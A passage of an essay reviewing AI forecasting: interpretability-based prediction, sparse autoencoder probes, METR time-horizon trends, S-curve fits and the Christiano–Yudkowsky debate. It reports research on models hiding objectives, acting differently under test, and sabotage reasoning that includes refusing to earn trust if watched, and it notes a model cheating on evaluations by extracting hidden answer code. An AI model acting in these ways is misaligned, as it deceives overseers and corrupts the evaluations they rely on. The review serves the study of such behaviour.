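Two models with the same perfect test record may have learned different rules, which will give different answers on inputs unlike those in the test. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation by training 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses, using examples for which two rules always gave the same answer. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()(", but only the counting rule accepts "())(".

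All the models labeled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On strings like "())(", some followed the counting rule and others leaned toward the nesting rule. Another 18 models judged these strings by their first symbol alone, which they had not done on familiar strings.

The researchers looked for clues in the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much it draws on each earlier position in the text. On familiar strings, some models had a head that reliably distinguished the positions where more parentheses had closed than opened. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on more than half of the unfamiliar strings. About a third of the models that followed the rule this often had no such head.

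Li and colleagues then made forecasts for models they had set aside. One forecast used only three training settings and no internal evidence. The settings were the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the weight decay (which discourages large weights). The table shows areas under the curve.

| Basis of the forecast | New models with familiar training settings | New models with an unfamiliar combination of settings |
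|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics on attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The training settings work like the factors in Burgess's parole table. They gave the best forecasts when the researchers had records of similar models, but were barely better than a coin toss without them. Forecasts from the internal evidence also lost some accuracy without those records, but much less. General statistics that ignored nesting did at least as well, so knowing what the head did was apparently not essential.

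The head didn't always help produce the behavior it predicted, either. When the researchers flattened the models' attention so that no position stood out, models with one kind of nesting head followed the nesting rule less, but models with another kind followed it more. Somebody who removed that second kind of head to discourage nesting would increase it instead. This isn't a problem for forecasting, because a cue can help predict a behavior without causing it.

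A clue that is right 96% of the time is almost as decisive as a broken leg. The researchers got a similar but weaker result with 79 models that turned English statements into questions. They knew how reliable the first clue was only because they had trained hundreds of models and observed what each one did, and a developer with one large model has no such population to learn from.

Huang and colleagues worked with a single existing model, and their best method, counterfactual simulation, requires some knowledge of how the model does a task. One task is to determine whether a price lies between two limits. The researchers locate the internal state that records an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. They copy this state from a new prompt into the network while it processes other prompts that it usually answers correctly. If the copied state reliably leads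 to the answer that the new prompt calls for, they conclude that the model is using its normal method and predict that its answer to the new prompt is right.

They tested the predictors on prompts altered in ways that shouldn't change the right method, such as writing prices in a different currency format. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten tests, four of which appear here:

| Change to the prompts | Best confidence score | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
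|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in a different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names in a different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Distracting text added to exam questions | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Instruction task reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The ordinary probe did no better than confidence in any of these rows, though it did better in some of the other tests. When the researchers rephrased the sentences in the name task, the probe's score fell to 0.44, worse than chance. The forecaster therefore needed to know which internal states mattered, as well as having access to them.

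Counterfactual simulation led by the most on prices and names, where researchers already understood the model's method well. Its lead was small on exam questions, which share little except their multiple-choice format. Each prediction also takes many runs of the network, and the result can depend on how the researchers score it. A cruder version got only 0.62 on the currency test.

Even so, this is the best evidence here that understanding how a model works can improve a forecast. If a model gives a confident answer to an unfamiliar prompt but has not computed something the right answer depends on, a forecaster has good reason to overrule the confidence score.

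Researchers can also use an internal finding to decide what to test, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) recommends. Li and colleagues mention a study in which Wes Gurnee and others inspected attention patterns in a model doing a counting task, then built a visual illusion to exploit a weakness they found. Such a test checks the interpretation, so the forecaster doesn't have to take it on trust.

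### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Finding the right internal states by hand is slow, and many researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would do it automatically. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's internal state as a mixture of a few features from a list of thousands or millions, and to rebuild the state from that description. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept, such as living rooms or Italy, so people can read the state as a short list of concepts.

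*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes classify text more accurately when they use sparse autoencoder features, which turn a model's internal numbers into readable concepts, than when they use the raw numbers. Both kinds of probe rely on internal states, so the study can't show whether internal states are better predictors than outputs. It also didn't test how well probes forecast what a model will do.

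The researchers assembled 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. For each task, they chose the best method using one set of cases and measured its accuracy on another. With plenty of good data, they chose a feature probe for only 14 tasks, and including feature probes among the options made the results slightly worse on average. Feature probes also gave no average advantage when data were scarce, lopsided or partly mislabeled.

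Feature probes also tended to do worse than ordinary probes on eight tasks with altered prompts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an area under the curve of 0.99, but its score was only 0.64 on French translations because it doesn't respond to the French phrase. Anyone who knew this would ignore the feature's English record when checking French text. This is a real example of a broken leg found by looking inside a model, although a short test in French would also have revealed the problem.

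An earlier study had found a slight advantage for feature probes. Kantamneni and colleagues got a similar result by letting the feature probes use a whole text while the baselines used only its end. The share of tasks on which the feature probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text. They write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

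Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that feature probes did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. Partly because of this, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The two groups shared members, so their results are not fully independent. Another group, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

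These results count only against one tool, not internal evidence in general, because the ordinary probes that beat it also use internal states. They resemble Dawes's finding about weights because in both cases a simple equation did at least as well as a more elaborate account of the same data.

### Models that may behave differently when tested

If a model passes all of 3,000 random tests, its failure rate on tests of that kind is probably below 0.1%. But if it can distinguish tests from ordinary use and behaves better during tests, this figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, and running another 3,000 tests won't change that.

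*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on finding what a model conceals. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that scores replies as human raters would. The researchers trained a model on documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and not to reveal why it did so. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests it had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it had learned reward models favor.

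Four teams investigated the model without knowing about its hidden objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it.

This result may not show the value of internal access, because the successful teams all found the answer through the training documents about the flaws. The fastest team located those documents with a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues say that a simpler search for passages with related meanings could have done the same. They also found other uses of sparse autoencoders that beat the simple search. To separate the value of the weights from that of the data, they would have needed a team with only one of the two. The teams also differed in size and experience.

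Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a copy of the model and data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so other researchers could run that comparison.

The incriminating documents worked like a broken leg. Anyone could read them, no count of the model's ordinary replies would have included them, and they completely changed what a forecaster should expect. But they were in the training data rather than the network.

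An auditor can also learn quite a lot about a model from its behavior alone. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested the five models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who didn't know which models were which, had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage training above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

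Only one saboteur had clearly higher average scores for misbehavior than the harmless models, and the agent flagged only that one in its summary reports. Bowman caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

In one of these, an employee pressed the model to release another AI system without authorization. The model refused, but its written reasoning included a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and the observation that refusing might earn it trust if the request was a test. Someone who only counted refusals would have recorded this as good behavior.

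Such a transcript comes close to meeting Meehl's standard for overruling a formula, because anybody can read it and it needs little interpretation. The evidence didn't show up in the averages because even the harmless models often behaved erratically. In the same way, a clinician's few good overrides of a rule can go unnoticed among the careless ones.

However, the researchers had not trained these models to hide their sabotage. A model that recognized the audit and wrote nothing incriminating might have passed. Studying a model's internals could be most valuable in that situation, but neither audit shows that it would work.

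Suppose researchers found an internal state that appears when a model recognizes a test. If suppressing that state made the model start sabotaging its work, while leaving its other abilities intact, that would be a good reason to overrule a prediction of good behavior based on thousands of clean transcripts. Finding the state wouldn't by itself justify distrusting the model, which might behave just as well when nobody is testing it.

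## How trend models of AI progress work

A forecaster who wants to know what next year's best AI model will be able to do can use a trend model, which plays the part of the actuarial table in AI forecasting. Burgess's table drew on 3,000 parolees, whereas a trend model has a single series of measurements and a curve that extends it. (Whether one series can do the work of a table of cases is disputed.)

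Some trends relate performance to the resources that go into training. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, to the computing power used to train it. A typical law has the form *L* = *E* + *aC*⁻ᵇ, where *L* is loss, *C* is computing power and *E* is a floor that no amount of computing power can get below. If *b* is 0.05, using ten times as much computing power cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%. Researchers can fit such a law to small models and predict the loss of much larger ones quite well. But loss is a much weaker guide to how well a model performs tasks, which is what users care about. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published data on the relationship between loss and task performance. They found that the simple trend forecasters hope for fitted closely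 in only 39% of cases, and that minor changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, leaves out loss and computing power and plots performance against release dates. Its measure, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), is the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR calculates the trend in four steps:

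1. It assembles tasks that a program can score as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version of the suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours.
2. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two. If it has no usable times for a task, it relies on an expert's estimate.
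3. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates.
4. METR plots the models' time horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on such a scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in the third step is

*p* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β],

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Suppose *h* is 60 minutes and β is 0.6. The model should then succeed at 82% of five-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks. Its time horizon at 80% success is only six minutes.

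A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. AI models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

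### Three doubling times from one series

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) reported how fast the horizon had been doubling over three periods:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Long forecasts depend heavily on the period used to fit the trend. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, the slowest trend reaches a working month (about 167 hours) in February 2028 and the fastest in January 2027. A longer period provides more data but may mix an older, slower pace with the current one, while a shorter period follows recent changes but includes few models. METR had run only 14 models on the new suite.

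The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's previous suite of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. It dropped to 131 days on the new suite, partly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give another reason to be careful with models from the GPT-4 era. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian allow the rate to vary, and they found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their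 curves also predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's method did. They don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

### Predicting Claude Opus 4.6 from Claude Opus 4.5

In January, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on November 24, 2025, at 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, on February 5, 2026. If the horizon doubles every *D* days, the forecast for Opus 4.6 is 320 × 2^(73/*D*) minutes.

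| Doubling time | Forecast for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 197 days | 6.9 hours |
| 131 days | 7.9 hours |
| 89 days | 9.4 hours |
| METR's measurement | 12.0 hours (11 hours 59 minutes) |

All three forecasts were too low, and the horizon would have had to double in about two months to get from one measurement to the other. But the measurements are too imprecise to establish that pace. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and the 719 minutes measured for Opus 4.6 is just inside it. Both models attempted the same suite, so their measurements share some of the error, and the overlap doesn't mean that the models may be equally good.

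METR also corrected its method between the two readings. Until March 2026, its software included a penalty that made the success curves too shallow, which lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reported that removing the penalty reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon should be 20% lower, the forecasts fall to 5.5, 6.3 and 7.6 hours and miss by more.

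But the same note reports that without the public tasks, which are about 15% of the total, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, between the two slower forecasts. Most other models' horizons change by no more than 10%. Much of the difference comes from four public machine-learning tasks, on which Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the result just shows how much a few tasks can matter. I therefore don't count this as a clear failure of the trend. The forecast also starts from a single model, so any luck in that model's score carries over into the forecast, whereas a forecast from the fitted line would average some of it out.

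### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

Exponential growth can't continue forever, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential. The usual S-curve, the logistic, rises almost exponentially at first, passes an inflection point at half its ceiling and then levels off. When an exponential would have reached *E*, a logistic with ceiling *K* has reached *E*/(1 + *E*/*K*). That is only 9% below the exponential when *E* is a tenth of *K*, and 50% below at the inflection point. METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so a forecaster looking at single readings might not notice the bend until the horizon was halfway to its ceiling.

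METR rejects the logistic curve partly because it has seen no slowdown, and partly because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, but it doesn't show that progress will never level off.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued for an S-curve. They fitted one to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and estimated that the inflection point had already passed, on June 6, 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

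That comparison favors the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the horizons themselves, while METR fits their logarithms. Errors are squared before averaging, so a 20-minute error for a recent model adds 400 to the total, while forecasting ten minutes for an early model that managed five adds only 25. The S-curve could therefore score well by matching the latest few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves on the same data they had fitted.

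They don't state a ceiling, but we can estimate it, because a logistic's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The leading models from just before and just after the inflection point in June 2025 had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the old suite, so the ceiling must be a little over three hours. METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on that suite, although the lower end of its interval was 110 minutes. The later estimate for Opus 4.6, on the new suite, was 12 hours, far above the curve.

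Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which the horizon is the product of two S-curves. One represents an AI model's basic abilities, and the other represents reasoning, which is what it gains from training to work through a problem in writing before it answers. They estimated the inflection points at November 2024 and June 2026. They proved that a product of S-curves with staggered inflection points can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. On this view, progress will stop being exponential unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and we can't predict that from a curve.

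The two-part model's forecasts nearly matched METR's seven-month trend until about July 3, 2026, and then flattened. Measured time horizons soon exceeded both. The latest model in the data had a time horizon of 173 minutes, which would grow to about 6.4 hours by July 2026 if it doubled every 196 days. Opus 4.6 had already passed 6.4 hours in February, even on the private tasks alone, and Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours.

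METR's newest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), published on November 20, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. So the plateau had not appeared by November, at least on tasks that a program can check, though it could still come later. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, without making a rigorous forecast of their own.

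### Too few long tasks

METR needed new tasks because the best models could do nearly all of the old ones. Its progress report for February 2026 described the suite as "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026), and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. According to The Decoder, only five tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

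For the other long tasks, METR relies on estimates, about 80% of which are within a factor of four of the true length. Errors in these estimates probably exaggerate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks that appear longest are often ones with overestimated lengths. METR's March note suggests that allowing for such errors could reduce the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though this range is very uncertain.

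When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the success curve. In one check, METR pretended that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and those failures had made the fitted curve shallower, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length.

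Cheating causes an even bigger problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
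|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. A forecaster who added the model to the trend would have to choose one of them. At a doubling time of 89 days, the gap between the first and the last equals more than a year of progress.

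Even a perfectly measured horizon would apply only to tasks like those in the suite. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most paid work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents completed real research tasks at the company:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
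| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If we fit METR's curve to these figures, using the midpoint of each range, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. It doubles about every five months, much as in METR's trend, but the starting horizon is much shorter. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the success curve became flatter. These estimates are rough because each curve rests on two points and the 80% horizon lies well outside them.

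The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar figure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which puts the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks at 16 minutes after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible ones. Forecasts extrapolated from METR's benchmark give a horizon 33 times as long. Some of this gap may come from how people estimate task lengths, since METR times professionals who are new to a task, and an expert who already knows the project could be much faster.

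METR also tested judgment more directly in its November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI measures AI progress with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The index uses item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. This method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, from the pattern of scores. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B and another has scores on B and C, their scores on B help put all three benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch can therefore continue the index after a benchmark becomes too easy, as long as some models have scores on both the old benchmarks and the new ones.

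But the index's units have no everyday meaning. Readers can relate a horizon of 12 hours to the work a model can do, but they can interpret a score of 150 only by comparing it with other scores. If the index rises by the same amount each year, the logarithm of a model's odds of success on a given test item also rises steadily, but this doesn't show how fast the model's usefulness is growing.

The two measures still have a lot in common. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' abilities on METR's tasks with a similar method and then rescaled them. The result was almost identical to METR's plot of time horizons. According to Naam, a rise of about five points on Epoch's index goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested. A forecaster could use this to convert a 15-point rise into three doublings, but the conversion is another trend and may fail for models beyond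 the range METR can measure.

Anthropic keeps a similar index, which METR used to investigate whether AI is speeding up the company's research. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This estimate includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that one could still argue from public models alone that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump at Mythos.

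The choice of period also matters here. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look like a bigger acceleration than it was. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative.

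## The case for trends and the case for causal models in AI forecasting

Meehl's findings suggest a simple argument for relying on trends to forecast AI. Formulas usually match or beat clinicians who know more about the case. In AI forecasting, the trend line is like the formula, and the expert on how AI works is like the clinician. So when the expert and the trend line disagree about what AI will be able to do in three years, the expert's knowledge should carry less weight.

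Formulas generally predicted better than experts on the questions that Meehl and his successors studied, though nearly half of the studies in Grove's review were ties and doctors do about as well as many medical rules. Those formulas had also predicted well on cases with known outcomes. Studies of parolees and patients can't show that trend lines have a similar record in AI.

The second premise is much weaker. Meehl compared two ways of combining evidence, whereas people who argue about AI trends mostly disagree about which evidence to use. A causal model of AI progress can be an equation, which makes it mechanical prediction too. Trend forecasters also have to choose a benchmark, a starting year and a type of curve, often by informal judgment. METR's doubling time ranges from 89 to 197 days depending on the starting year alone. Meehl's results are therefore a reason to write causal models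 down and score their forecasts, not to leave causes out of forecasting.

AI experts also know very different things. Tracing the circuits one network uses for modular addition helps little with a forecast for 2029, which concerns networks nobody has trained yet. An expert who knows nothing about circuits may still know a lot about how many chips companies can buy, how much they plan to spend, how much data they have and how fast training methods are improving. These inputs affect every future model, so anyone who wants to improve on a trend line should start with them.

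### Why trends can outlast the reasons for them

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended the use of trends in forecasting in several online debates in 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that historically "trend extrapolation works extraordinarily well relative to other kinds of forecasting". To judge a forecast quickly, he checks whether it continues a trend and how far ahead it extends.

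One reason to trust a trend is that it includes the effects of causes nobody has listed. Suppose a benchmark score rises because of faster chips, bigger budgets, better data and hundreds of small improvements to training. A forecaster who knows only about the chips and budgets will expect progress to stop when chips stop getting faster and budgets stop growing. Christiano also argued that as more people work on a technology, each improvement matters less and overall progress becomes more predictable.

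Obstacles are easier to foresee than ways around them. Forecasters can see that companies will run short of good training text, but the method that gets around the shortage may not exist yet. A forecaster who reasons from known causes will therefore tend to predict a slowdown too early. A long exponential trend may be a series of S-curves, in which a new method takes over as the old one levels off. Interest in AI collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, for example, but neither "AI winter" is easy to see in a graph of how well computers played chess.

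The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) attributes repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness". In its example, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's data and published it on the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend. This is a good example of predicting a ceiling too soon, but it doesn't show how long the exponential will last. The next method may not arrive in time to continue the trend, and progress could stay flat for years between one S-curve and the next.

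Another argument for trends is that people can fit a causal story to any outcome. Somebody will blame a shortage of data if AI progress slows next year, or credit AI's help with research if it speeds up. Either story may sound convincing, but it isn't worth much unless its author told it in advance.

### How far ahead of schedule was AlphaGo?

The hardest case for Christiano was the board game Go. Programs had improved steadily for decades before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Christiano measured the jump in Elo points, which rate players by the results of their games. He put earlier progress at about 200 points a year, and estimated that AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the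 trend. After considering the extra hardware and flaws in the ratings, he guessed that it was really about ten years ahead.

He explained the jump by pointing out that few people had worked on Go programs until a large company took an interest. He thought big jumps happen in neglected areas and become rare once a technology becomes an industry with heavy investment. He expected them to become rare in language models and other commercially valuable AI too.

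Yudkowsky replied that he didn't remember anyone in the field announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that programs were about to beat the champions. He also suspected that people choose the measure of progress afterwards to make events look predictable. Christiano had first measured the gap in stones, the unit of a Go handicap, which made the gap look smaller. But he used a graph of earlier progress that dated from 2014, so nobody had drawn it to fit AlphaGo.

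Christiano's explanation is plausible, but it relies on causes. To know whether a trend is reliable, he has to know how much people are already spending and how many easy improvements are left. In the same discussion, Ajeya Cotra, who was then working on her own AI forecasts, said that he looks at how effort has reduced the price of computing and made software more efficient, then projects how fast that effort will grow. So even the leading defender of trends in this debate was extending several curves that he had chosen for causal reasons.

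### There is only one history of AI

Burgess could have tested his parole table on thousands more men, but AI has progressed only once. The 14 models METR measured came from a few companies that learned from one another's work, so they are more like 14 measurements of one parolee than measurements of 14 different men. A forecaster can fit a curve to the early years and test it on the later ones, but that is a single test and doesn't show how often such curves stop fitting.

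Suppose a trend has held for seven years and we know nothing else about it. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, gives it an 8/11 (73%) chance of lasting three more years. The rule assumes that every possible yearly chance of a break was equally likely at the start. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives 84%. With 3,000 cases the choice of starting assumption would make almost no difference, but with seven years it changes the chance of a break within three years from 27% to 16%.

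Christiano responded to this shortage of data by looking at other technologies. He expected AI to develop like computers, airplanes, solar panels, genome sequencing and almost everything else, and he asked Yudkowsky which technologies besides nuclear weapons had changed as abruptly as Yudkowsky expected AI to. This approach provides many histories instead of one, but someone has to decide which are relevant. The table draws on this discussion and on an earlier exchange between the two about one of Christiano's essays.

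| Comparison | What it suggests about AI | Reply from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and solar panels | Steady improvement as investment grows | People who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one |
| The Wright brothers' airplane | A prototype suddenly does what earlier machines couldn't | It needed years of improvement before it was important |
| The atomic bomb | One project produces a huge jump in power | It took years and tens of billions of dollars, and it is the most extreme case available |
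| Apes and humans | A fairly small change in the brain produces vastly greater abilities | Evolution wasn't selecting for useful technology, but AI developers are |

Grove and Meehl faced a similar problem when they asked which reference class to use in estimating Meehl's chance of dying within a year. An insurer can use records of thousands of deaths to check which reference class predicts best. Nobody can do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, because there are no records of earlier civilizations that built it.

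Yudkowsky accepts base rates only when the cases are similar enough. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he imagines someone reasoning that because the human brain runs on about 20 watts, AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. This is absurd because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, so the number of operations in a brain is no better as a base rate.

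His example shows that some comparisons are worthless, but not that this one is. Computing power limited what AI could do at the scale of a brain, while energy has long been cheap enough that it didn't. A forecaster would still need evidence that an AI needs about as much computing power as the brain uses.

In "Taboo 'Outside View'" (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo observed that forecasters use "outside view" to mean taking a base rate from a reference class, but also extending trends, deferring to experts and several other methods. He recommended naming the particular method, because evidence that one of them works doesn't automatically support the rest. Similarly, Meehl's evidence for actuarial prediction doesn't automatically support extending a trend line.

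### What happens when the causes change

Extrapolation fails when the process behind a trend changes. Spain's economy grew quickly for years before the financial crisis of 2008, and anyone who extended that growth through the following decade would have been badly wrong. World population grew faster and faster for centuries, but its growth rate peaked in the 1960s. Someone who knew that families were getting smaller had good reason to expect population to fall below the earlier trend.

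Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. He extended a graph of computing power and predicted that a supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010. By Yudkowsky's account, one did in 2008, but AGI did not follow.

Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on three things:

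1. How much computing power is available.
2. How much researchers know about building intelligent systems.
3. How much computing power AGI requires, given what researchers know.

Moravec's graph showed only the growth in available computing power. The computing power that AGI requires falls as knowledge grows, and AGI becomes possible once available power reaches that requirement. We can't work out when this will happen from the trend in available power alone, however precisely we know it.

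Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what Moravec had forecast. The same book predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would match the brain by 2030, and Christiano took this later date as Moravec's real forecast for human-level AI. He pointed out that 2030 would make Moravec one of the most accurate forecasters of his time. Both dates come from the same curve and the same estimate of the brain, so the curve can't show whether AGI needs one expensive machine or cheap machines that thousands of researchers can use.

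Small changes can also have large effects near a threshold. Christiano had argued in his essay that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. With a multiplication factor of 0.999, 1,000 neutrons fall to about seven after 5,000 generations, but with a factor of 1.001 they grow to about 148,000. On a graph, the rise in the factor would look tiny and smooth. He expects something similar when AI becomes able to improve itself.

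In the conversation that followed, Christiano said that if a system could improve itself explosively in a day, one built years earlier could have done so in a month. The explosion would then have started with the earlier, slower system. This argument is persuasive if developers build and use the weaker systems, and if the gap between the weaker and stronger systems is years, though Yudkowsky thinks it could be hours.

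Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, took a position between these two in "More Is Different for AI" (2022). He argued that making AI systems larger can give them qualitatively new behavior, so forecasters need thought experiments as well as measurements of current systems. But he also thought findings from current systems often apply surprisingly well to later ones.

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives an example of what extrapolation can miss. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It didn't include answering questions, programming, mathematics or generating images, which were among the most prominent uses of AI by 2025. A forecaster who extended the trends in that table might have predicted better speech recognition but would have had no programming trend to extend. Erdil concludes that extrapolation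 is often better for predicting the pace of progress on tasks AI can already do at a basic level, and that reasoning from first principles is better for tasks it can't do yet.

### Building a forecast from the inputs

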